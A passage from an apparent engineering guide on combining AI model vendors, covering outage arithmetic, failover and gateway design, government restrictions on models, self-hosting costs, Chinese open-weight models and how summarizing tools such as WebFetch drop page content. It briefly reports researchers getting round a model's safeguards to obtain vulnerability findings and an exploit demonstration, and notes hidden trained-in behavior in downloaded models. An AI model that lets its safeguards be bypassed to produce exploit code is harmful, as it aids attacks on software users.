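Mixing models without providing substitutes makes a system less reliable. In the library example, Claude planned and decided, GPT-6.2 Sol read the pages and Gemini checked the draft. If all three have to work, the agent is down for about 11 hours a month, three times as long as with Claude alone. If the library accepts an unchecked draft when Gemini is down, that falls to 7.3 hours. If the software can give any of the three jobs to any of the three vendors, the agent is more reliable than it would be with one vendor.

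Adding a less reliable supplier can increase downtime the most. At the September figures, a team that used only OpenAI's API would have had about 26 minutes of downtime a month. Adding a Claude model as a required reader would have raised that to 4.1 hours. Using two sizes of model from one vendor adds less risk because one outage often stops both, but the models can also fail separately. Anthropic logged a 19-minute incident on September 3 that affected only Claude Sonnet 5. Another Claude model would have been a sufficient backup during that incident.

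In practice, systems with backups have far more than one minute of downtime a month. *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to* reports that AI responses at Assembled, which sells customer support software, had 99.97% effective uptime after the company introduced automatic switching between vendors, or 13 minutes of downtime a month. Assembled also says the average switch used to take more than five minutes and now takes a fraction of a second. Testing prompts on several vendors' models added 20–30% to its prompt development time.

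### When suppliers fail together

The calculation for two suppliers depends heavily on the assumption that they fail independently. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime coincides with the other's, both are down for about 22 minutes a month, 20 times the estimate that assumes independence.

On the morning of September 3, Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all had problems. Anthropic's longer incident lasted from 6:26 to 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI's began at about 7:45 and overlapped with it for at least 75 minutes. Given the availability Notebookcheck found for the Claude and ChatGPT chat products, independent failures would produce that much overlap only once in six or seven years.

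At least two of the failures may have had a common cause. SpaceX, which runs Grok, said an outage at its Memphis data center had affected the service, and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. Anthropic doesn't give a cause in its incident notes, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed. Customers who had chosen Grok as a backup for Claude could hardly have known that both might depend on SpaceX's servers.

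OpenAI blamed the ChatGPT outage on a routing error. Some people suggested that Claude and Grok users had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, says shifted traffic and automatic retries may have put pressure on the other vendors, but the outages may also have been unrelated. Claude had been failing for over an hour before ChatGPT did, which fits a surge but is weak evidence against OpenAI's explanation.

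When a vendor fails, the surge of customers switching away from it can overload their backups. If three vendors carry equal traffic and one fails, the other two receive 50% more when everybody switches. Retries can make the load far larger. If an agent's software, its gateway and the vendor's client library each try a failed call three times independently, a single request can become 27 calls. Backups are therefore least dependable in the biggest outages, when the most customers need them. A team can also hit the backup's rate limit if its allowance covers occasional tests but not its full traffic.

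The September outage was less serious for agents than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's incident covered parts of ChatGPT and Codex, and the reports don't mention its API. A program that called Claude through Anthropic's API may well have been able to switch to OpenAI's. Google posted no incident for Gemini, although Tauschek cites outside monitoring that showed a shorter period of failures in the Gemini API. An open-weight model on the team's own hardware would not have depended on the shared data centers.

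### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A government order can cut off access to a model, a risk that uptime figures don't measure. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cybersecurity defense. Three days later, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees.

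Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what led to the order. Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards by prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that such a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a commercial model.

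On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

The suspension lasted about 18 days, as much downtime as a service with 99.5% availability would have in ten years. The model was only three days old, so few customers can have built much around it, which probably limited the damage. An order against a model that companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

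The order applied to Fable wherever it ran, so buying it through several clouds wouldn't have helped. Anthropic had to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, so a team that had tested its agent on Opus could have switched to it that evening without a second vendor.

Fable returned with a new safety classifier, a small model that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to satisfy the government. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A team that resumed using Fable therefore needed to test its agent again, because a different model might answer some of its requests.

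### The Pentagon's order against a vendor

A second dispute affected all of Anthropic's models but only some of its customers. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following sequence of events, taken from the court's opinion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused the day before. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

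The supply chain risk label bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. A federal court in California temporarily blocked one designation on March 26, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). A judge there found that designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to pause the other designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one.

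Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force at that time.

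Anyone who had to comply could not safely wait for the courts, because the 180 days ended on September 2, three weeks before the appeals court ruled. The label covers the vendor, so Opus would not have worked as a backup for Fable, and a defense contractor needed another company's model. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

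A contractor with a mixed stack may still be using Claude after removing it from the main role, because Claude may also be reading documents, reviewing drafts or serving as the backup. If another vendor fails, automatic switching could send defense work to Claude without anyone noticing. The software therefore needs a separate list of permitted backups for each kind of work.

### How software switches models

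Switching automatically requires the software to recognize a failure, decide how long to wait and know where to send the request next. A typical system does this in five steps:

1. Health checks. The software regularly sends each model a short test request and records the errors and response times of real requests. It shouldn't rely on the vendor's status page. ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, found that Anthropic's page lagged behind the trouble users were having during a Claude failure on April 13.
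2. Timeouts. If an answer doesn't start within a set time, the software gives up on the call. The limit has to allow for models that reason at length, since a slow answer to a hard question isn't a failure.
3. Retries. The software tries again after a temporary error, usually waiting longer each time and adding a small random delay so that thousands of customers don't all retry at the same moment. It shouldn't retry a request that the vendor rejected as invalid.
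4. Fallback. After one or two failures, the software sends the request to the backup model.
5. Circuit breaker. When many requests to a model have failed, the software stops sending it new ones and uses the backup directly. It tests the first model occasionally and returns to it once it has recovered.

Retries work poorly in a long outage because calls to large models are slow. With a 60-second timeout, four attempts and waits of one, two and four seconds between them, a user could wait just over four minutes and still get no answer. In a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, Manuja argued that retries followed by a circuit breaker are not enough for language models because repeated calls are slow and expensive, and recommended sending each failed request to a second vendor. When speed is essential, the software can send every request to both vendors at once, which avoids the wait but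 means paying for two answers.

Salesforce combines the last two steps in Agentforce, its product for building agents. A "soft failover" sends an individual failed request to a backup, and a circuit breaker moves all traffic there if the failures are significant. The backup is an equivalent model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. This should keep the agent's behavior much the same, but it would help little if a government order or a retirement affected the model itself.

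### Slack's second cloud

Slack described in a 2026 engineering post how it developed its failover system over three years. It started in 2023 by running models on Amazon's cloud, on processors it had to reserve and manage itself. In 2024 it moved to Amazon's Bedrock, which manages the processors, and at first bought reserved capacity there, sometimes with commitments of up to six months. Slack had to pay for enough capacity to cover the busiest mornings in the US, and it sometimes put off using a better model until a commitment ended.

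Slack then moved less urgent work, such as nightly summaries, to capacity that Amazon shares among customers and bills by use. Features that needed quick answers kept their reserved capacity, and their excess requests went to the shared pool. The shared pool was less predictable, so Slack gave each feature a ranked list of models and had the software move down the list when one performed badly. But all of those models ran on Amazon's cloud, so a failure of the whole cloud could have stopped them all. By early 2026 Slack had added Google's Vertex AI.

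Slack's circuit breaker monitors how long a model takes to start answering, how often its server returns errors and how long the slowest tenth of requests take. If any of these gets bad enough, the software moves traffic to another model that suits the feature. It still sends a few requests to the failing model and gradually sends more as the model recovers, because returning all the traffic at once could overload it again. Slack also monitors trends in customer feedback, which may reveal a decline in quality that causes no errors.

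Using a second cloud created extra work for Slack. Amazon and Google use different error messages for the same problem, so Slack had to translate them into a common form before its software could respond correctly. Slack also built its own monitoring to cover both clouds, and found it harder to calculate what each feature costs when requests move between clouds. Engineers on call now have to understand both systems.

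Slack reports about 10% better quality on complex reasoning and 67% less delay on some short tasks, but it credits these gains to having more models to choose from. It gives no uptime figures before and after the change, so the post is more useful as a description of how failover works than as evidence of how much downtime it prevents. Most of the features it mentions, such as search and summaries, are also easy to switch to another model. If a summary fails halfway through, another model can write it again.

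### Resuming a half-finished task

An agent that sends emails or places orders may repeat them if it restarts a task after an outage. Suppose the library's agent is asking five software companies for price quotes, and its model becomes unavailable after the third email. If the software restarts the whole task with another model, the first three companies receive the same request twice. If the agent had been buying licenses, the library might pay for them twice.

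When a model fails partway through a task, a new model can continue from the right place if the software saves the agent's record after every step. For example, if the old model had sent three of five emails, the record shows that two are left to send. If the new model comes from another vendor, the software first converts the tool calls in the record to that vendor's format. If the old model failed while writing a tool call, the software should discard the fragment and have the new model redo that step.

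It's harder to recover when nobody knows whether an action took place. The software may have told the mail server to send the fourth email, then lost the connection before it received confirmation. It can prepare for this by recording each action with a unique number before carrying it out, and adding the result afterward. If an action has no recorded result, the software should check the sent-mail folder before trying again. Many payment services accept such a number, called an idempotency key, with a request and ignore a second request that has the same one.

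Switching models makes duplicate actions harder to detect because the new model may word an email differently or contact the companies in another order. Software that looks for duplicates by comparing texts would then miss them. The software, not the model, should therefore assign each action a number that identifies its purpose, such as "quote request to company four". If there is no way to check whether an important action took place, the safest course is to stop and ask a person.

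Resuming with another vendor also adds cost, because the new model must process the whole record without a cache. A team may prefer to pause long tasks during a short outage and switch only the urgent ones. The new model may also continue the task differently than the old one would have.

### The gateway as a weak point

Most teams use a gateway instead of writing all this software themselves. A gateway is a program or service that gives an application one interface to many vendors' models and handles API keys, logging and switching. OpenRouter runs one as a service, and LiteLLM is one that companies can install themselves.

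If every request passes through the gateway, the system can't be more reliable than the gateway. A gateway with 99.9% availability is down for 44 minutes a month, while two independent suppliers would both be down for only one minute. A gateway with 99.5% availability would cancel out the benefit of the second supplier. Slack says its design removed single points of failure, but its own routing layer could still become one. Running several copies of the gateway protects against a failed server, but not against a bad update or a wrong setting that reaches every copy.

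A gateway is also an attractive target because it holds the keys to every vendor's account. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* records that the attackers uploaded both versions at 10:39 UTC and PyPI quarantined them about three hours later, at 13:38.

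LiteLLM's maintainer, Berri AI, confirmed the attack and traced it to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner the company used when building new versions, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the LiteLLM attack to a campaign that began five days earlier with an attack on Trivy and later hit other packages.

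The malicious code searched for passwords and keys, including cloud credentials and the configuration files where developers often keep their AI model keys. It could also stay on a machine after the first installation, so removing the package wasn't necessarily enough. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the security company Sonatype advised replacing every key that might have been exposed, and in many cases rebuilding the affected systems from scratch. A company with a mixed stack might have to replace the keys for its main supplier and all its backup suppliers on the same day.

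Teams that had fixed their installation to an earlier version would not have downloaded the malicious ones automatically. Waiting a few days before installing a new version would also have avoided them, since PyPI removed both within hours. Giving the gateway its own key for each vendor, with a spending limit, reduces what a thief can do with a stolen key. A team can also keep a separate key for one vendor outside the gateway, so that its application can call that vendor directly if the gateway fails or has to be shut down.

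## Data rules, own hardware and open weights

Every supplier a team adds receives its data, which the team isn't always free to share. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets companies send personal data outside the European Economic Area only under certain conditions. A client's contract may forbid sending documents to any outside company, and many firms have their own rules about source code or unpublished accounts. Rules that require data to stay in a particular country or region are called data residency rules.

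A mixed system can follow data rules by using a model on the team's own machines to read restricted material and sending a rented model only what the team has cleared.

### Splitting one email between two models

Suppose a reader named Maria Keller emails the library. She gives her card number, explains that she has been having chemotherapy since March and couldn't return her books, and asks the library to cancel a $14 fine. She adds that she drives the school bus in Ashby, so she can only come in after four. A split system could handle the email like this:

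1. Ordinary software marks the email as restricted because it arrived in the readers' mailbox. It doesn't ask a model to judge whether the contents are sensitive.
2. A local model reads the email, looks up the reader's record and writes a version without personal details.
3. A filter searches that version for card numbers, addresses and names on the membership list, and holds it back if it finds any.
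4. The rented model receives the cleared version, applies the library's policy on fines and drafts a reply with a placeholder for the name.
5. Software at the library puts the name back and sends the reply.

The original email can still get out in other ways. A gateway may log the full text of every request, or an error report may include it. If the local model stops responding, the software's usual failover rule will send Keller's email to an outside vendor. Restricted work needs a local backup, or it has to wait.

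### What a cleared text can still reveal

Removing the name and card number from Keller's email doesn't make it anonymous. If Ashby has only one school bus, anyone who lives there can tell who wrote it, and the text links her to cancer treatment. So the email may still count as personal data under the GDPR.

A summary might leave out the bus but still mention the chemotherapy, because her illness is the reason for the request. It is safer to have the local model fill in a form with a few fixed choices, such as "request: cancel fine", "amount: under $20", "reason: illness" and "earlier cancellations: none". The rented model needs nothing else to apply the policy, and a form leaves far less room for stray details than free text. A person can handle requests that don't fit the form.

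Messages that are harmless individually can also reveal private information when combined. If the software uses the same placeholder for Keller in every email, the vendor could combine a year of her requests into a profile. If the rented model can send follow-up questions to the local model, each answer may reveal a little more, so the limit on outgoing information has to apply to the whole exchange.

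Even a good redaction tool will miss some identifying details at high volume. If it catches 99% of them and each email contains five, about 5% of emails will go out with at least one detail intact. A team can estimate its own rate by putting invented names and facts into test emails and searching the outgoing text for them, but this only measures the kinds of detail the testers thought of.

### Three ways to run a model

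| | Vendor's service | Cloud's hosted copy | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the text | The model's developer | The cloud company | Nobody outside |
| Choice of models | All of that vendor's models | Closed and open models the cloud offers | Open-weight models only |
| Payment | By the token | By the token or for reserved capacity | Purchase, electricity and staff |
| Who can withdraw the model | The vendor or a government | The vendor, the cloud or a government | Nobody can delete it, but a government can forbid its use |
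| Who repairs it | The vendor | The cloud company | The team |

Using a copy of a model hosted by a cloud provider is often enough to satisfy data rules. A bank that already keeps its records with a cloud company can use a model there without giving those records to anyone new, and a regional endpoint keeps the processing in one geographic area. However, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the servers are in Europe.

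A team can also rent processors by the hour and run an open-weight model on them. The team then controls the model without making a large purchase, but its text is still on another company's machines.

### The cost of a token on one's own hardware

A server costs the same to buy whether it works all day or sits idle, so the cost of each token depends heavily on utilisation, the share of its full capacity that the team actually uses. Let *P* be the purchase price, *s* the share of it recovered at resale, *Y* the lifetime in years, *E* the hourly cost of electricity at full load, *T* the tokens processed per second at full load and *u* the utilisation. With 8,760 hours in a year, a million tokens cost

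[*P* × (1 − *s*) / (8,760 × *Y* × *u*) + *E*] × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × *T*)

This treats an idle server as using no electricity, which slightly favors buying.

Jiang and colleagues provide realistic values. They put the price of an H100, a common Nvidia processor for AI, at $50,000, with a three-year life and 10% recovered at resale. That comes to $1.71 an hour for the purchase and $0.18 for electricity. Four H100s running Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, wrote 4,565 tokens a second in their tests, and reading cost about the same per token as writing. Substituting these figures gives a cost per million tokens of about

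$0.42 / *u* + $0.04

or 46 cents at full utilisation and $2.13 at 20%.

Suppose a company uses this server to make notes on web pages, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 300 for each page. The break-even point depends on which rented model would otherwise do the work, at the prices of late 2026:

| Rented model | Cost per million tokens for this work | Utilisation at which owning is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
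| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.47 | 9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.23 | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.70 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.36 | Never |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.11 | Never |

A server that is fully busy during a 40-hour week and idle the rest of the time has a utilisation of 24%, which is above the 19% needed to cost less than Sol. The library would have to process about 7,300 pages a day to reach 19%, and its 40 pages would keep the server busy for about 90 seconds. If it ran that job once a day, it would pay $164 a day for hardware to do work that Haiku could do for five cents.

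The comparisons with Opus and Sol matter only if the local Qwen model is good enough to replace them. If Haiku is good enough and the rules allow it, owning a server won't save money on this work. A better-tuned server might read faster than the one Jiang and colleagues measured, but even at full load it would need to read about 19,000 tokens a second, four times their figure, to match Haiku's price. A team that buys hardware for reading therefore needs a reason other than saving money, such as data rules.

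Staff can cost nearly as much as the machines. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends a quarter of their time on the system, that adds $5.71 an hour, compared with $7.57 for the four processors and their electricity. This raises the break-even point with Sol to 35%, and owning the hardware never becomes cheaper than using DeepSeek at its off-peak price.

Buying processors is also hard to justify when a team can rent them by the hour. Jiang and colleagues found H100s renting for $1.80 to $2.00 an hour in May 2026, about what it costs to own one bought at list price and kept busy all the time. If a team can return rented processors when it doesn't need them, buying at list price saves almost nothing. For used processors at $38,000 with cheaper electricity, Jiang and colleagues' formula gives $1.41 an hour, although they list $1.51. At $1.41, buying is cheaper than renting if the processors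 are busy at least about three quarters of the time.

Keeping hardware longer lowers the cost, and combining different processors could keep older ones useful for longer. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (Asgar, Nguyen and Katti, 2025) reports preliminary results in which H100s combined with Intel's Gaudi 3 processors had a total cost similar to that of the newest uniform systems for some work. One of the three researchers worked at Intel when they wrote the paper.

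Adding processors can raise the cost per token. When Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B on eight H100s instead of four, each token cost 3.7 times as much because the processors lost time exchanging data. A single consumer graphics card running a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters generated a million tokens for 11 cents at full load. That setup would suit a small organisation like the library better, if such a small model can do the job.

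### A rented planner with a local worker

Besides the rented pairs of planners and workers described earlier, Jiang and colleagues also tested mixtures of rented and local models in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*. They ran two Qwen models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on H100s, and rented GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1. In the main mixed arrangement, a rented model wrote a short plan, and a local model used the tools and read the results.

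This division could also help with data rules, because the local worker reads the documents. But the planner still receives the task, which may contain private details. The researchers measured accuracy and cost, but not whether confidential information reached the planner.

| Field | Best pair, both rented | Best rented planner with a local worker |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 80.2% | 80.6% |
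| Clinical records | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Financial documents | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| General tool use | 80.4% | 69.5% |
| Fixing software bugs | 76.2% | 52.0% |

In the first three fields, a local worker model did as well as a rented one. On the mathematics problems, using Opus as the planner and Qwen3.5-27B as the worker cost 10.8 cents per problem, compared with $1.28 for Opus in both roles. That is about a twelvefold saving, but elsewhere the paper gives the saving as roughly fivefold for the same two teams.

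Local workers did much worse at tool use and bug fixing. The choice of planner also affected tool use, where Qwen3.5-27B reached 69.5% with MiniMax planning but only 28.4% with GLM. Bug fixing worked better with a local planner and a rented worker. A small local GPT-OSS model planning for a rented GLM worker fixed 72.0% of bugs, but this setup sends the source code to the outside model, so it doesn't help a company that needs to keep its code secret.

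The most useful result for anyone with restricted documents came from the financial questions. A pair of local Qwen models, in which the 4-billion-parameter model planned and the 27-billion-parameter model carried out the plan, answered 60.0% correctly at 0.9 cents per question. This pair beat every rented pair, and no data had to leave the site.

The cost figures are based on a server handling 1,000 tasks at once and include only the time the benchmark was running. If the processors were busy a fifth of the time, the local part of the bill would be nearly five times as high. Jiang and colleagues also reported a 44-point gain on bug fixing for a rented pair, but the gain was eight points when they compared the pair with the best single-model team at the same cost.

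### What a downloaded model protects against

An open-weight model protects a team against losing access. Once the team has downloaded the weights, the developer can't retire that version, raise its price or close the team's account. A suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 would not stop a copy on the team's own server from running, though a government could still make it illegal to use that copy.

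A downloaded model keeps any bias, weakness or hidden behavior from its original training. The team can test for problems and retrain the model to reduce them, but testing may miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. The team also has to learn of flaws and replace the model itself, because no vendor will install a correction on the team's server.

Some model licences restrict commercial use or require large companies to make a separate agreement, and a developer can attach stricter terms to its next version. A team can keep using the old version under the old terms, but that version will gradually fall behind newer models. A customer or government may also ban models from a particular country, and running such a model on servers elsewhere does not change its origin.

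### The dispute over Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American companies use them largely because of price. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favored Alibaba's Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Companies can also adapt the models to their own work. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional advisory commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

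On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called this trend a security risk in a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report. They had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US, where one summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Spending figures therefore don't show how widely American companies use these models.

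The committees accept that running a model in the US greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They are also concerned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Running the models in the US doesn't prevent this. Closed American models carry some of the same risk, since customers can't inspect their training either, but the Chinese government has less power over their developers.

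The chairmen compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes their warning that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash gave a shorter estimate of six months to replace one model built into a larger system. Unlike network equipment, software can be replaced without sending crews to cell towers. But the chairmen rightly note that renamed and modified copies are harder to find than equipment, so a company should keep a record of the origin of every model it uses.

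Some of the report's evidence concerns attackers more than ordinary business users. The chairmen warn that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu is very good at hacking, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. That may be a serious danger, but attackers could still download the model if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

The report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an August article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, had quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. The newspaper is not a neutral source, but the chairmen themselves concede that the US has no competitive open-weight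 alternative at the price and performance companies want.

Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are now cheaper than DeepSeek's hosted models, so price is a weaker reason to choose a Chinese model than it was when Chesky spoke. The case for one is stronger when a company needs to run the model itself or modify it heavily. Even then, a federal contractor has reason to avoid Chinese models, because replacing one after a ban would cost more than choosing another model now.

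### China's own restrictions

China may also limit what its companies release. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

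Under this exemption, a team that has already downloaded a Qwen model could keep using it, but access to the next version is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A team that expects regular free upgrades from a Chinese developer should therefore have an alternative model in mind.

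### Microsoft's search for a cheaper model

Microsoft confirmed to Axios in June 2026 that it was exploring DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, or another open-source model as a cheaper option for Copilot Cowork, an agent it sells to businesses (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft DeepSeek*). Cowork ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Copilot, said some customers used it for hundreds of tasks a week and that costs "can go very high".

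Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reports that any DeepSeek model would be optional and would run entirely on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under its data-residency controls. Microsoft had also retrained the model and added safeguards, partly to reduce bias. These measures address where the data goes and some concerns about training, but the model would still be Chinese.

The same day, Microsoft promised a cheaper model called Cowork 1 within weeks, in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Microsoft told Axios it would confirm its choice of model when the cheaper option came out, so the June reports don't establish that Cowork 1 is a version of DeepSeek.

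In July, Chang (2026) reported in *Microsoft evaluates Kimi K3 for Copilot to lower inference costs* that Microsoft was also evaluating Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and had started adding it to Azure. TechNode's *Microsoft reportedly evaluates Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Copilot* (2026) described internal tests of whether Kimi could take over some requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Microsoft's evaluation of DeepSeek is well established, while the evidence that it evaluated Kimi comes from press reports. Neither evaluation shows that Microsoft put a Chinese model into the finished product.

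## Small models that read for large ones

In the library example, Opus recommended a product based on Haiku's notes, which were 3% as long as the web pages. Some widely used agents already read the web this way, and researchers have started to measure how much such notes leave out.

### One page through WebFetch

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads web pages with a tool called WebFetch. Take a page where a software vendor lists its prices. It gives the yearly support fee and, further down, offers to import up to 50,000 old records. The library has 80,000. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes what happens to such a page, and Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, adds details from watching the tool run:

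1. The main model writes the page's address and a question, such as "What does support cost after the first year?"
2. Claude Code downloads the page. If the page is in HTML, the format browsers display, the software converts it to Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links.
3. If the text exceeds a fixed length, the software cuts off the rest. In October 2025 the limit was 100 kilobytes, or roughly 25,000 tokens.
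4. A small model receives the text and the question. Shilkov found Claude Haiku 3.5 in this role, with instructions to answer concisely from the page alone, limit quotations to 125 characters and paraphrase everything else.
5. The main model receives the answer.

The main model now has the support fee but not the import limit, because its question didn't cover importing records. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design" and warns that if the tool reports that a page doesn't mention something, the reason may only be that the question didn't cover it.

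Shilkov reported that WebFetch never returned the page itself. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the main model receives the small model's answer "for most fetches", but the documentation doesn't specify when it receives the page instead. If the address redirects to a different site, the main model gets a notice with both addresses and has to fetch the new one. If the small model is overloaded, Claude Code tries again and eventually returns an error. Before version 2.1.212, the text of that error could reach the main model as if it had come from the page. The main model can also avoid the small model by downloading the page with curl, a command-line program.

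Some text is lost before the small model reads anything. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, independent tester rhyannonjoy tried a different fetch tool that Anthropic offers through its API. Navigation menus filled the first 60–65% of one short page, by Claude's estimate. The API tool kept the documentation that followed, which Claude Code had lost. It returned little more than a title for a long page that relied on JavaScript to display its text.

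Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, works much like WebFetch by default, but it marks where it cuts off a long page and has a mode that returns the whole text. Unless the developer chooses another model to read the page, the agent's own model reads it in a separate call, as Opus did when it wrote its own notes for the library.

### Subagents, history summaries and filters

Agents also shorten code, their own records and web pages by other methods, which lose different things.

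| Method | What shortens the text | What the main model receives | Where the original is |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFetch | A small model that answers one question | The answer | On the web |
| Subagent that searches code | A model that chooses which files to open | A report | On disk |
| Summary of the agent's history | A model that rewrites the record | The summary in place of the record | Often gone, unless the agent can repeat the step |
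| Filter | A program that the main model writes | Exact extracts | On the web or on disk |

A subagent is a second agent with its own context window that does part of a job and reports back. Willison (2025) quotes Catherine Wu, the product manager for Claude Code, as saying that Haiku 4.5 powers Claude Code's Explore subagent, which gathers information about a project's code. Like WebFetch, a subagent can leave out a fact from what it reads, and it can also fail to open the right file. But it can follow a lead from one file to the next, while WebFetch answers a single question about a single page.

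Agent systems often summarize an agent's history during long runs. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, in which those that needed their context shortened used 44% of all tokens. The median shortening removed 73% of the context. The paper also compares three agents' methods. OpenHands replaces the older half of its record with a summary. Google's Gemini CLI summarizes the older 70% and keeps the rest word for word. Claude Code waits until the context window is almost full, then clears old tool results and summarizes everything that remains.

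A filter copies parts of a page exactly instead of paraphrasing them, so it can't misstate a price. The fetch tool in Anthropic's API gives the main model the full page, but a version from February 2026 lets the model write a program that selects the relevant parts first. The model may write this program without knowing how the page is worded. A filter that keeps only lines with a dollar sign, for example, would find a support fee but miss an import limit. Filters therefore suit tables and other regular data better than prose.

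### What the deciding model can't recover

If the deciding model receives only the note, it can't learn anything about the page that the note leaves out. Information theory expresses this as an inequality. If *X* is the page, *Z* the note and *Y* the final answer, then

*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*)

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one text reveals about another. A better deciding model can draw better conclusions from the note and fill some gaps from general knowledge, but it has no way to work out this vendor's import limit.

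Often the large model also can't tell that anything is missing. A note that gives the support fee but omits the import limit looks just as complete as a note about a page that had no limit.

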